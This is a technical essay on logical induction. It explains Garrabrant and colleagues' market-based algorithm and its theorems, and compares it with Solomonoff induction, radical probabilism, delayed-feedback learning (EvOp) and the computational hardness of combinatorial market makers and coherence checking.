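The trader's purchases follow a polynomial-time rule that uses the market's prices, so the assumption applies to them. In the long run 10% of the shares pay out. After enough purchases, the average payout is at least 0.095 per share, and no share cost more than 0.09. Even if we count the one unsettled share as worthless, N purchases leave the trader with at least

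0.005N − 1.

The trader's profit grows without limit, so the trader exploits the market. No trader can exploit a logical inductor, so the price can be below 0.08 on only finitely many days. The same argument works for any gap below 0.1 and, with a trader who sells shares, for any gap above it.

The argument also applies to claims that are all true, which are "pseudorandom" with a frequency of 100%. If a polynomial-time program can write out an endless sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n converges to 1, however long its proof is. If a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists, the market will still come to assign high probability to the claim that the output for each new input is 0, 1 or 2, long before anyone could finish running the program. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa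 Ramanujan's unproved results after verifying enough of them.

### Coherence, calibration and self-trust

Three more theorems describe how the prices behave in the long run. All of them assume that the axioms are consistent and that the deductive process eventually rules out exactly the worlds that contradict them.

Under these conditions, the price of each sentence converges. If a price kept moving from below 0.4 to above 0.6 and back, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, gaining at least 0.2 each time. The limiting prices are also coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability, because traders would exploit any lasting violation. In the limit, every theorem therefore has a price of 1 and every refutable sentence a price of 0. Sentences that the axioms cannot settle keep prices strictly between 0 and 1.

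The prices may be incoherent on any given day, but they come to reflect relationships between sentences before they reflect which sentences are true. For the slow program, the sum of the day-n prices of the three possible outputs for input n approaches 1 as n grows, even while the prices give no indication of which output is correct.

The calibration theorem applies to any sequence of sentences that a polynomial-time program can write out, provided the axioms prove or disprove each one. Suppose infinitely many of these sentences have a price between 0.79 and 0.81 on the day the market first has to price them. If the proportion of true sentences among them converges, its limit is in that range. Otherwise, the proportion keeps returning to the range or arbitrarily close to it.

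The second case can happen even when the prices are as good as possible. For example, sentences could come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where each group has its own unpredictable digit of pi that decides whether its sentences are all true or all false. A price of 0.5 is right for each sentence. But if the group of 1,000 turns out true, at least 90% of the sentences so far are true, and a false group of 10,000 would then bring that share below 10%. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the average error converges to zero on selections where a polynomial-time program can work out each answer before the market has to price the next sentence.

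Self-trust concerns sentences about the market's own future prices, so it also requires axioms that can describe computations. Let φ be a claim and p a threshold. Roughly, the theorem states that

probability now of φ, given that its later price will be above p, is at least p.

Given that a claim's later price will be above 0.95, the market would price the claim at about 0.95 or more now, even if its current price without that information is low. This guarantee holds only in the limit. The claims must again come from a polynomial-time program, and the later day must be reasonably easy to calculate.

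The threshold also has to be gradual, because of claims like "my price on that later day will be below 0.5". Given that the later price will be at least 0.5, this claim is false, and the market should price it near 0. Given only that the later price will be very close to 0.5, the market prices the claim at about 0.5. The market can therefore trust its future prices in general without trusting them about paradoxical claims like this one.

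Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm to be computable and hard to exploit, and the other properties followed. They see this as evidence that their criterion captures part of what good reasoning under limited computation means. The range of these properties supports that view. But the criterion doesn't constrain the prices on any single day, so a reasoner who has to act on a particular day needs another kind of guarantee. For example, if someone set all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 to zero, the whole sequence would still be a logical inductor.

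### What the method cannot do

The algorithm is extremely slow. MarketMaker searches for prices by brute force, and TradingFirm adds another trader every day. Garrabrant and colleagues do not give a running time because it depends on arbitrary choices, such as the order in which TradingFirm lists traders. They compare the algorithm to Solomonoff's uncomputable mixture, in that both are theoretical ideals that might inspire practical methods.

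If a logical inductor's axioms are strong enough to describe computations, there is no computable bound on how long a theorem's price takes to approach 1, however efficient the inductor is. With such a bound, we could decide whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while watching the sentence's price. If the sentence were a theorem, we would eventually find a proof. If it were not, its price would settle below 1 and eventually miss a deadline that every theorem meets. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of such axioms.

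Someone who wants a good price for Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, also cannot direct the algorithm's computation towards sentences that bear on it. New ideas come only from working through the list of all possible traders. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore claim only a weak solution to the problem of Einstein and Mercury's orbit. A trader that joins late can profit from a pattern in old data, but the method does not explain how a scientist thinks up a good theory.

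In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman proposed that a reasoner who sees more and more instances of a true generalization should approach certainty in it. A logical inductor fails this test, known as Gaifman inductivity, whenever the axioms cannot prove the generalization. For example, it learns to expect that no contradiction in Peano arithmetic will turn up within any length of proof that a program can specify, but its price for "Peano arithmetic is consistent" never converges to 1. No computable method can satisfy both Gaifman inductivity and coherence in the limit.

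### Later versions

The construction also works with time limits other than polynomial time. A market that only had to withstand linear-time traders would run faster but learn fewer patterns. The market could also assign probabilities to sentences about the pixels of a webcam image, and so handle both logical and empirical uncertainty.

A later reformulation, bounded oracle induction, replaces MarketMaker's search with a reflective oracle, an idealized device that answers whether a program's probability of outputting 1 is above or below a given threshold. The program may itself consult the oracle. When the probability exactly equals the threshold, the oracle may answer at random, which avoids paradoxes much as continuity does.

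In this version, each trader spreads one dollar over the possible sequences of bits. If the trader put a fraction T on the actual sequence and the market gave it a probability of P, the trader gets back T/P dollars. A Kelly bettor's wealth changes by the same ratio when a bet settles. Buying one share in a claim priced at 0.3 is equivalent to spreading 30 cents over the sequences in which the claim is true and the other 70 cents over all sequences, both in proportion to the market's probabilities. This equivalence works for traders who never risk more than a dollar a day. The new version keeps all the theorems of the original if such traders are enough to guarantee them, which is a conjecture.

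## What traders can do that hypotheses cannot, and the reverse

Logical induction follows the same broad plan as Solomonoff induction, the Bayesian mixture over every environment that a program could generate. Both methods enumerate all programs of some type and give more initial weight to the short or early ones. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the shared approach as consulting a series of experts, rewarding accuracy and penalizing complexity. A program in a logical inductor only has to place bets, whereas a program in Solomonoff's mixture has to predict everything the forecaster will observe.

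### How Solomonoff's mixture works

Suppose someone chooses each bit of a computer program by tossing a coin, and then runs the program. A particular program of k bits comes up with probability 2^(−k), so short programs are much likelier than long ones. The mixture's probability for a string of observations x is the chance that the output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), over all programs p whose output begins with x.

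The sum leaves out any program that is just a shorter one with unused bits added. To predict the next bit, the forecaster divides M(x followed by 1) by M(x). This is Bayes' rule, because programs that got an earlier bit wrong drop out and the rest keep their relative weights.

If a 100-bit program generates the observations, its starting weight is 2^(−100). The usual regret bound then limits the mixture's total log loss to 100 ln 2, or 69.3, however long the sequence runs.

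Mathematicians call M a universal semimeasure, "semi" because some programs stop printing, so the probabilities that the next bit is 0 and that it is 1 can add up to less than 1. No program can compute M, since there is no general way to tell whether a program that has stopped printing will ever start again. We can approximate M(x) from below by running more programs for longer and adding up the weights of those that have printed x so far, but we never know how far the sum still is from M(x).

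### What a trader can leave out

A trader sees the pooled forecast, so it can specialize in correcting a single inconsistency, such as a price gap between two claims that mean the same thing. A hypothesis in a Bayesian mixture makes its own forecast without access to the mixture's, so it cannot contribute only a correction.

Many traders can also influence prices at the same time, without competing to be the one true description. If there are 20 unrelated patterns, each of which may or may not hold, a market needs 20 traders, one for each pattern. A Bayesian whose hypotheses are complete descriptions needs one hypothesis for every combination of patterns, which is 2²⁰, or about a million. Solomonoff's mixture contains all of these because it contains every program, but a reasoner with limited computing time could not run them. Kosoy's incomplete models also avoid this problem.

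The two methods also differ in when a forecast has to be good. Solomonoff's guarantee counts only the forecast made just before each bit appears. Suppose each bit encodes a slow theorem prover's verdict on the next sentence in a list. A program that runs the same prover one step faster would score perfectly, even if it gave no useful probability for any sentence until just before the answer arrived. In a logical inductor, traders can bet on a sentence long before its answer arrives, so a pattern can affect the price much earlier.

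On the other hand, the mixture has a guarantee that the market lacks. The 69.3 in the example is a fixed limit on total loss that we can calculate in advance from the length of the program. Nothing comparable limits a logical inductor's total log loss.

### Where the two meet

A logical inductor's limiting prices are coherent, so they form a probability measure over the worlds consistent with its axioms. For example, if A and B cannot both be true, the limiting price of "A or B" must equal the sum of their limiting prices. If A and B settle at 0.3 and 0.4 while "A or B" settles at 0.6, a trader can sell one share each of A and B for a total of 0.7 and buy one share of "A or B" for 0.6. Once the deductive process has ruled out A and B both being true, the payouts cancel in every plausible world and the trader gains 0.1 a day.

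To compare these prices with Solomonoff's mixture, we add symbols for a sequence of observed bits, about which the axioms say nothing. Let P(x) be the limiting price of the claim that the sequence begins with x. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

P(x) > C × M(x)

for every finite string x, where C is a positive constant that does not depend on x. In terms of log loss, the limiting prices never fall more than ln(1/C) behind Solomonoff's mixture, however long the string. This is what it means for the prices to dominate the semimeasure.

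A simpler theorem about single sentences shows how traders keep probabilities from falling too low. A trader with one dollar spends 50 cents on a share when the price falls below 1/2, 25 cents on another when it falls below 1/4, and so on. If the price approached zero, the trader would keep accumulating shares while spending at most a dollar in total. If the axioms cannot refute the sentence, all those shares pay out in some plausible world, so the trader would exploit the market. A refinement shows that the limiting price of such a sentence is at least a constant times 2^(−k), where k is the length of the shortest program that prints the sentence. This lower bound is higher for simpler sentences, much as Solomonoff's mixture gives more initial weight to simpler programs.

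The domination is strict, so M does not dominate the limiting prices. For any factor, such as a million, there is a string whose probability under the limiting prices is more than that many times its probability under M.

The difference comes from sequences that encode arithmetic, where the nth bit records whether the nth sentence of arithmetic is true. The limiting prices give positive probability to the set of sequences that satisfy the axioms of Peano arithmetic and decide every sentence consistently. Solomonoff's mixture M gives this set zero probability. If M gave it positive probability, a program with access to random coin tosses would have a positive chance of printing such a sequence, which is known to be impossible. This is also why we cannot get a good logical reasoner by conditioning M on one more axiom of Peano arithmetic each day, because the probability of all the axioms so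 far shrinks towards zero and the conditional probabilities may become unreliable.

The theorem concerns limiting prices, which the inductor never reaches on any particular day, so it does not guarantee how fast prices converge. Strict domination rules out such a guarantee. Suppose a program could compute a day by which each price would be within a given distance of its limit. We could then run the inductor until that day and compute the limiting prices as accurately as we liked. But M dominates every computable probability measure, so it would dominate the limiting prices, contradicting the theorem.

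### Can any inexploitable reasoner be read as a market?

Garrabrant and colleagues simulate a market to produce prices that no polynomial-time trader can exploit. John Wentworth argues in *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* that we can interpret any such prices as coming from a market, whatever method produced them.

The proof starts with a series of prices and one trader, T. We add a second trader, R, who always places the opposite orders. Purchases then match sales at the given prices, so these are the prices of a market that contains T and R.

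So far this would work for any prices, however bad, because R could lose money forever. Wentworth therefore gives every trader a finite budget. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 0.5 and T buys a share every day. Once the proof appears, R loses 0.5 a day, so a budget of 100 runs out after 200 days. If T cannot exploit the prices, T's gains have an upper limit, and R's losses have the same limit. R can then trade forever with a budget larger than that limit. The argument extends to all polynomial-time traders at once, provided the sum of their budgets is finite.

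This result is less informative than it sounds, because R, which we construct from the prices and the other traders' orders, may be as complicated as whatever produced the prices. Wentworth acknowledges that a logical inductor need not simulate a market. The result resembles theorems showing that a consistent chooser acts as if it maximizes a utility function, whether or not it calculates one.

Even the original algorithm has no trader in R's position, since MarketMaker takes the other side of TradingFirm's orders. *Betting on what is un-falsifiable and un-verifiable* makes the broader objection that logical induction is not just a market, because it adds several constructions to one. For instance, it values unsettled shares in every plausible world, which an ordinary exchange does not do.

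### Changing one's mind without a certain observation

Bayes' rule describes changes of belief that begin when the reasoner becomes certain of something. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought this too narrow. In his example, someone glimpses a tablecloth in poor light and comes to give "it is green" a probability of 0.6, without becoming certain of anything that would justify that number. *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, by Richard Bradley, explains that Jeffrey's "radical probabilism" is the view that a change of belief can be justified without newly learned certainties, and that learning has no ideal, unbiased starting point.

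Jeffrey's best-known rule covers the case in which experience changes the probability of A to c but leaves alone everything that is conditional on A or on its denial:

new probability of B = c × P(B given A) + (1 − c) × P(B given not A).

If the cloth is Ann's with probability 0.9 when green and 0.2 otherwise, the new probability that it is Ann's is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. Setting c to 1 gives Bayes' rule.

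With this rule, the order of experiences can matter. Suppose claims A and B each have a probability of 0.5 and agree 80% of the time. Setting B to 0.6 and then A to 0.6 leaves A at 0.6 and B at 0.623, while the opposite order leaves A at 0.623 and B at 0.6. The computer scientist Judea Pearl preferred to record the strength of each piece of evidence, which here is odds of 3 to 2 in favour of each claim. Multiplying each claim's current odds by 3/2 takes both claims to 0.656 in either order.

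Philosophers call an update rigid when it leaves the conditional probabilities fixed, but thinking often changes them. Someone who gives B a probability of 0.5 given A, and then works out that A implies B, should raise that conditional probability to 1 without having observed anything. Yablo (2026) argues in *Fine-Grained Evidence* for non-rigid updates in another case, when learning that a claim is true also changes our views about what makes it true. For example, a crash in the kitchen may convince us that something broke, and also that if something broke, it was a plate.

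If beliefs can change in almost any way, it is unclear what would count as irrational. The usual argument for Bayes' rule relies on a bookmaker who knows how a person will respond to evidence. Suppose a person would pay 0.5 today for a ticket that is worth 1 if they are ill, with a refund if their test is negative, but will value the ticket at only 0.3 after a positive test. A bookmaker who knows this can sell them the ticket today, buy it back for 0.3 after a positive test, and use a side bet to profit from a negative one too. Without knowing which way the person's beliefs will move, the bookmaker cannot tell whether to buy or sell. People who are still thinking a problem through often cannot predict how their own beliefs will move either, because they cannot know the result of a calculation before finishing it.

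A reasoner's probability for a claim today has to equal the expected value of its probability tomorrow, or a bookmaker can make a riskless profit from it. Suppose a reasoner gives a claim a probability of 0.5 today but expects to give it 0.6 tomorrow, on average. A bookmaker buys a share in the claim from the reasoner for 0.5 and sells the reasoner, for 0.6, a ticket that pays whatever tomorrow's probability turns out to be. Tomorrow the bookmaker sells the share back at that probability, which exactly covers the payment on the ticket, and keeps 0.1.

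The philosopher Brian Skyrms proved that a reasoner in one version of Jeffrey's theory meets a stronger condition. Conditional on its later probability for a claim being p, the reasoner gives the claim probability p now. A logical inductor meets only a softened form of this condition, because some sentences refer to their own prices. Both forms cover beliefs the reasoner would reach by further thinking, but not beliefs scrambled by a drug.

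We can still condition a logical inductor on a claim. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if we divide the price of "A and B" by the price of B, for every sentence A, and cap the ratio at 1, we get the prices of a logical inductor that has B as an extra axiom. The cap is needed because the ratio can exceed 1 on a particular day. For example, if "A and B" is priced at 0.12 and B at 0.01, the ratio is 12. The theorem does not mean that prices change from day to day by conditioning.

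### Markets without true-or-false claims

The market in logical induction builds in classical logic by valuing shares only in worlds where every sentence is true or false. Buying one share of a sentence and one of its negation for 0.8 in total therefore counts as a gain of 0.2, even if nobody ever settles either one. Someone who doubts that every claim must be true or false has no reason to accept that valuation.

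Abram Demski drops the assumption in a pair of posts ending with *Market Logic II*, and asks what logic is left. The goods can be anything with a price between 0 and 1. One good implies another if swapping the first for the second can never lose money. A dollar represents truth, because no good is ever worth more. Anyone who sells a share of G that they do not own must set aside a dollar to cover it. Their position is therefore worth 1 minus the price of G, and it represents "not G".

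Suppose "G or H" is a contract that pays out whichever good is worth more. If G is worth 0.3 and "not G" is worth 0.7, then "G or not G" is worth 0.7, although in classical logic it is always true. If the contract instead pays the sum of the two prices, up to a maximum of 1, then "G or not G" is worth 1, but "G or G" is worth 0.6, twice as much as G. Each contract breaks a classical law that the other keeps, and the two have the same value when every price is 0 or 1. In *Market Truth*, Demski identifies the result as Łukasiewicz logic, an existing system in which claims can be partly true.

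*Market Truth* also treats evidence as a kind of trading. A camera becomes a trader with infinitely more money than the others, who can hold a price at 1 for as long as necessary. A glimpse in poor light is like a trader who pushes a price only part of the way. A theorem prover with the camera's resources can impose classical logic on the sentences of arithmetic and leave other goods alone. Demski tentatively thinks the market's nonclassical logic suits vague ideas that nobody has made precise, though it remains an open question when a market would come to treat them classically. For mathematical claims with definite answers, dropping classical logic gains little.

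### Mercury's orbit and old evidence

Traders are at a disadvantage when a new idea explains old data. In 1915, for example, general relativity explained a drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had reported in 1859. On a strict reading of Bayes' rule, a theory also gains no probability from a fact that is already certain.

Solomonoff's mixture does not have this problem. It contained a program for general relativity from the start, and that program would have gained weight as soon as the drift appeared in the data. A limited Bayesian who thinks of the theory only in 1915 can imitate this by giving it a starting weight and multiplying that weight by the probability the theory assigns to all the past data. If general relativity would have started at odds of 1 to 100 relative to Newton's theory, and it makes the recorded orbits 1,000 times as probable as Newton's does, it joins the list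 at odds of 10 to 1 in its favour.

*Problem of Old Evidence, the Paradox of Ignorance and Shapley Values* is more about how much credit each fact deserves. The Shapley value of a fact is its average contribution over every order in which someone could learn the facts. Suppose the theory has a probability of 0.1, which rises to 0.5 only when someone knows both that the drift exists and that the theory predicts it. Whichever fact they learn last adds the whole 0.4, so each fact has a Shapley value of 0.2. This divides the credit fairly, but the reasoner still needs another way to arrive at 0.5.

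A trader that brings general relativity to the market in 1915 earns nothing from past orbits, because claims about them have already settled, though old data can help it choose its bets. It may not earn much from Mercury's future orbits either, since a trader that simply extrapolated the measured drift would already have moved those prices close to the right values. The new trader has to find claims on which it disagrees with the market, such as how far the Sun bends starlight, which astronomers measured during the eclipse of 1919.

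Giving the new trader credit for the past is harder than giving it to a new hypothesis. It would be easy in a market of Kelly bettors with fixed beliefs, since their relative wealth depends only on their starting wealth and log losses. But traders in a logical inductor respond to prices. If the new trader had been trading since 1859, its orders would have changed the prices, and therefore everyone else's orders. Richard Ngo points out in *Towards a formal scientific epistemology* that we would apparently have to rerun the whole market.

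### Whether markets resemble science

Ngo argues that traders are more like scientific theories than Bayesian hypotheses are. At any time, most theories have not yet occurred to anyone. The theories that scientists do consider cover limited subjects, and several can be right together. The law of conservation of energy, for example, has no implications for the half-life of tritium. Scientists also fully accept a theory only after it has successfully predicted new data, which is how a trader earns money. Ngo places science between the two models because explaining old data also counts in science, though less than predicting new data.

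The market model fits less well when a theory changes. A physicist who corrects one mistaken part of a good theory expects the new version to keep most of the old one's credibility. A Bayesian can score the corrected hypothesis on past data, where it would have made nearly all the same forecasts as the original, but a corrected trader starts again with a new budget. Ngo considers letting traders donate money to each other or invest in each other, but is unsure which of these additions would matter.

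Scientists have good reason to give a theory less credit for explaining old data, because someone may have adjusted it to fit. The Bayesian reply is that a complexity penalty already corrects for this. Suppose someone modifies a program so that it reproduces 20 past coin tosses. The modification takes about 20 extra bits, and each bit halves the program's starting weight, so the weight falls by a factor of about a million. The modified program also makes those tosses about a million times as probable, so the two effects cancel. A theory that explains 20 results without the extra bits keeps the full gain. With this penalty in place, it makes no difference whether the theory or the data came first.

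This reply is correct if someone can measure the complexity. Ngo objects that nobody can count the bits in a theory in a scientist's head. Even a theory with precise equations needs auxiliary assumptions before it predicts anything, and adjustments are easy to hide in those assumptions. A commenter on Ngo's post suggests treating Solomonoff induction as the ideal and science as an attempt to approach it with a very inaccurate measure of complexity. This view seems better because it explains why scientists insist on advance predictions, since nobody can adjust a theory to fit data that do not exist yet. A reasoner that pools short programs can count their bits, so it has much less reason to ignore how a new program would have done on past data.

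## Late answers and the cost of consistent prices

Nobody can rank experts on their past predictions until the answers arrive. The regret bounds for exponential weights and Kelly markets assume that each answer comes before the next forecast. Short delays loosen these bounds by a limited amount. If every answer arrives within ten rounds, a forecaster can run ten copies of the algorithm in rotation, so that each copy has its last answer before its next turn. Under log loss, the bound for a thousand experts then rises from 6.9 to at most 69, and it still doesn't depend on the number of rounds.

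When a reasoner predicts the results of long computations, the delays before it learns the answers keep growing. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) gives the example of a physics simulator. A learner watches it run many small environments and must predict where a ball will end up in a much larger one. By the time the learner has enough computing power to run that environment, it is already making predictions about even larger ones.

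### A perfect forecaster with high regret

Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor show that with delays like these, even the best possible forecaster can have high regret. In their counterexample, forecasters predict one fair coin once, a second ten times, a third a hundred times and so on. They learn how each coin landed only after making all their predictions about it. Under squared loss, a forecaster who gives heads a probability of p loses (1 − p)² if the coin lands heads and p² if it lands tails. Since forecasters have no evidence about how a coin will land, the best forecast is always 0.5, which loses 0.25 each time.

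A gambler who always gives heads a probability of 1 can be ahead of this constant forecaster or behind it, depending on the latest coin. After five coins there have been 11,111 predictions, 10,000 of them about the fifth coin, and the constant forecaster has lost 2,778. If the fifth coin lands heads, the gambler has lost at most 1,111, however the earlier coins landed, and is ahead by at least 1,667, which is 15% of the largest possible loss. If the fifth coin lands tails, the gambler has lost at least 10,000 and is far behind. The sixth coin, with 100,000 predictions, can reverse either result.

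If we add a second gambler who always bets on tails, then after each coin one of the two has just been right on nine tenths of all the predictions so far, and has lost at most a tenth of the possible total. No forecaster can expect to lose less than a quarter of that total. Every forecaster's expected regret is therefore at least 15% of the number of predictions, so average regret cannot approach zero.

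High regret is a practical problem as well as a misleading statistic, because many algorithms use total losses to set their weights. Suppose a forecaster runs exponential weights on these three experts with a learning rate of 0.5, and the fourth coin lands heads. The heads gambler's total loss is then at least 167 lower than the constant forecaster's, so the heads gambler has almost all the weight. The algorithm therefore gives heads a probability close to 1 in all 10,000 predictions about the fifth coin. Its expected loss on them is about 5,000, twice that of the constant forecaster.

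One possible remedy is to weight the loss on the nth prediction by 1/n, so that later losses count less. Every coin then has about the same total weight, and the constant forecaster pulls ahead over many coins. But this works only for delays that grow at a particular rate. If forecasters predict the kth coin 10^(10^k) times, the latest coin again has about 90% of the total weight. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor object that tuning the discount to each environment would amount to building in the right forecaster.

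They expect similar trouble with real computations. Large simulated environments might share a chaotic subsystem that no expert can predict, and some experts could gamble on it in every environment at once.

### Scoring each coin once

The gamblers do well because one lucky guess counts thousands of times before anyone can check it. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor propose the EvOp algorithm, which compares experts only on predictions made after the answer to the previous comparison has arrived. In the coin environment, EvOp therefore compares experts on only one prediction per coin.

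EvOp works through a numbered list of experts, which may be infinite. For experts i and j and a whole number m, it searches the past for a prediction on which the two differ by more than 1/m. It then skips ahead until the answer to that prediction has arrived before looking for another. For squared loss, expert i's score against expert j is

i − j − m + Σ (lossᵢ − lossⱼ − ε/m²),

where the sum covers the selected predictions and ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. EvOp finds each expert's highest score over all j and m, which is the expert's worst result against any challenger. It then copies the forecast of the expert whose worst result is lowest.

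The terms outside the sum favour experts near the top of the list and make it harder for obscure challengers to count against them. The deduction of ε/m² requires a challenger to win by a margin that grows with the number of comparisons, so a lucky streak cannot permanently discredit a good expert. The deduction is too small to protect a bad expert, because under squared loss a forecast that differs from the true probability by d has an expected loss d² higher. An expert that differs from an optimal one by more than 1/m therefore has an expected loss more than 1/m² higher per comparison.

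In the coin environment, each gambler's average loss per coin is 0.25 higher than the constant forecaster's, so EvOp eventually settles on the constant forecaster. This takes a long time because ten coins require 1.1 billion predictions, and after those ten coins a gambler is behind by only 2.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6.

Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor prove that if some expert on the list makes the best possible predictions on a subsequence of the questions, EvOp's loss on those questions converges to that expert's. Experts may abstain, so different experts can be optimal on different questions. Suppose half the questions ask whether particular computer programs halt, which no method can predict in general, and the other half ask about late digits of pi. An expert that only answers the questions about pi can still guide EvOp on those. But the proof covers random outcomes,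 and applying it to pi would require a definition of what looks random to an expert with limited computing time, which the paper leaves open.

The guarantee has three main requirements:

- The answers to the optimal expert's questions must all arrive eventually.
- The loss function must be curved and must not be too steep. Squared loss qualifies, but log loss does not unless the experts avoid probabilities near 0 and 1.
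- Some expert must actually be optimal on the questions concerned. If the best available expert is merely good, EvOp may not learn to follow it.

The last requirement is a large concession, because regret bounds are attractive mainly for not requiring any expert to be right. EvOp needs an assumption much like the Bayesian one, though only for the subsequence in question.

The bounds on how long EvOp takes are also very poor, and Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor remark that even "weak" is an understatement. The bounds depend on how long answers take and how long the experts go without disagreeing. Each reduction in the chance of failure by a constant factor requires a fixed number of further rounds of delay, one after another. If a question asked on day n gets its answer on day n², ten such rounds starting on day 2 end on day 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with 309 digits.

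### How a logical inductor limits the gamblers

The coins behave like the growing groups of sentences that each depend on a single late digit of pi. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices a logical inductor gives these sentences, on the day it first has to price them, approach 0.5. The proof assumes that no polynomial-time rule can pick out sentences that are true at a rate other than one half, if the rule has to wait for the answers to earlier picks before making many more. It does not require any trader to be an optimal forecaster.

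The gamblers fail here because the market values unsettled shares in every plausible world. Suppose a trader buys one share in each of 10,000 such sentences at 0.5. It spends 5,000 and would lose it all in the plausible worlds where every share is worthless. Budgeter cancels the trader's later orders once possible losses like these reach the trader's budget. Each group is ten times as large as the last, so even a trader that has won every group will eventually reach one it can't afford.

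A more careful gambler could stake only what it can afford to lose. A larger group would then no longer help it, because it would win or lose a limited amount per digit and break even on average at a price of 0.5. If the price stayed at 0.6, a trader could sell one share in each group, waiting for the answer before moving to the next, and gain an average of 0.1 per group. EvOp also waits for each answer before making its next comparison.

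The market also makes forecasts consistent with one another, which EvOp does not. EvOp copies one expert at a time, so the probabilities it assigns to a program outputting 1 and to the program not outputting 1 might add up to 1.3. In a logical inductor, arbitrage would push the total back towards 1 even if the answer never arrived. EvOp's guarantee covers only questions that someone eventually answers.

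### The cost of checking every world

Valuing shares in every plausible world takes a lot of computation. Fifty unrelated sentences have 2⁵⁰ possible combinations of truth values, or about 10¹⁵. The budgeting step must find a trader's worst loss across all these combinations. The pricing step must then check the traders' combined profit across them for each list of prices it tries. Even if every price had to be a multiple of 0.1, there would be 11⁵⁰ possible lists, or about 10⁵².

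Garrabrant and colleagues expect that an inductor that spends longer computing each day's prices will need fewer days to approach its limiting prices, but they leave the terms of this trade-off as an open problem. Even with better engineering, there would be no computable bound on how long a theorem's price takes to approach 1. For practical use, they suggest choosing a narrow subject and a fixed set of fast traders, then using gradient descent to find roughly stable prices. They had not tested whether such a system would learn logical patterns.

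Any method that requires full coherence faces a similar obstacle. A list of probabilities is coherent if it is a weighted average of possible worlds, where each world assigns 1 to true claims and 0 to false ones. Georgakopoulos and colleagues showed in 1988 that checking whether a list is coherent is NP-complete. A solution to such a problem is quick to verify, but no known algorithm finds one in polynomial time in every case.

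For example, suppose a reasoner gives a probability of 1 to each of a thousand claims of the form "A or B or not C". Those probabilities are coherent only if some assignment of truth values makes all thousand claims true. Deciding whether one exists is 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. Anyone who had such an assignment could prove coherence by presenting it. With less extreme probabilities, a proof may need several assignments, but at most one more than the number of claims.

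### Exact prices are at least as hard as counting

Setting prices can be harder than checking them. In a market on a US presidential election, people might bet on claims such as "the Democrat wins Ohio and Florida but not Texas". Hanson's market maker, which raises a claim's price each time someone buys it, can in principle handle all such bets together. It keeps a weight on each of the 2⁵⁰ possible combinations of state results, and a claim's price is the share of the total weight on combinations that make it true.

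*Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* proves that calculating these prices exactly is #P-hard, even if people can bet only on claims of the form "A or B", where each part is an event or its denial. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check. The proof shows that the market's prices can be used to count the ways in which a set of "A or B" claims can all be true. That counting problem is #P-hard, even though it is easy to decide whether the claims can all be true.

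Take two events, A and B, and the claims "A or B" and "not A or B". The four possible results each start with a weight of 1. If someone buys enough shares in "A or B" to multiply the weight of every result that satisfies it by 4, the total weight becomes 13. The price of "not A or B" is now 9/13. The same purchase of shares in "not A or B" raises its price to 0.9 and produces these weights:

| Result | "A or B" | "Not A or B" | Final weight |
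|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | True | True | 16 |
| A only | True | False | 4 |
| B only | True | True | 16 |
| Neither | False | True | 4 |

Someone who sees only the prices can recover the total weight. The purchase raised the price by a factor of 0.9 ÷ (9/13), or 1.3, so the new total must be 4 × 13 / 1.3 = 40. Dividing by 16 and rounding down gives 2, the number of results that satisfy both claims. With N events, each purchase multiplies weights by 2^N, which is large enough to keep the other results from affecting the count. A fast method for calculating prices would therefore also let us count the results that satisfy all the claims quickly.

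The difficulty comes from promising a consistent price for every bet at any time. For bets such as "horse A finishes third", an auctioneer who only matches buyers with sellers can find the matches in polynomial time, but Hanson's prices are #P-hard to calculate. Changing the pricing formula does not necessarily help, since *Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers* (2025) proves that pricing is also #P-hard for a different kind of market maker.

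Exact Bayesian inference over such claims is also #P-hard, because Hanson's price is the posterior probability of a Bayesian who started with equal weight on every result. The purchase that multiplied some weights by 4 had the same effect as evidence four times as probable if "A or B" is true as if it is false. Solomonoff's mixture is harder still, because no program can calculate it. Pooling itself takes little computation, since averaging a thousand experts' probabilities for a single event takes a thousand multiplications. The hard part is keeping the answers to many linked questions consistent.

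Restricting the questions or accepting approximate prices can make the problem manageable. A market maker can compute exact prices in polynomial time for bets on how far a team will advance in a knockout tournament. For bets on finishing positions in a race, *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* adapts an expert algorithm that stores a table of each horse's probability of finishing in each position. After each trade, the market maker adjusts some entries and rescales the rows and columns so that each adds up to about 1. With ten horses, it stores 100 numbers instead of a weight for each of 3.6 million finishing orders, and the operator's possible loss stays bounded.

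### Coherence in small groups

Another approach is to require coherence only within small groups of claims. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, develops this idea for language models. A bettor takes the model's probabilities q as prices and buys x shares in each claim, where a negative x means a sale. The numbers of shares bought and sold add up to at most 1. The bettor's guaranteed profit is the lowest value, over all possible worlds, of

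Σ x × (truth value − q).

The model's exploitability is the largest guaranteed profit any bettor can make. Dragonevskiy also defines a limited version, written Inc_k, for bettors who may combine at most k claims linked by a rule of inference. With k = 2, a bettor can compare a claim with its denial, or two phrasings of the same claim. With k = 3, the bettor can also use rules such as "A, and if A then B, therefore B". A model "understands" a set of claims to degree (k, ε) if Inc_k is at most ε.

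The main theorem has three parts:

- Inc_k equals the largest distance between any permitted group's prices and the nearest coherent prices for that group. The distance is the largest change to any single price. Inc_k is therefore zero exactly when every permitted group is coherent on its own, which is called k-local consistency.
- Inc_k never falls as k rises, and it equals full exploitability when k reaches the number of claims.
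- For a fixed k, checking whether Inc_k is at most ε takes polynomial time, while checking whether full exploitability is zero is NP-complete.

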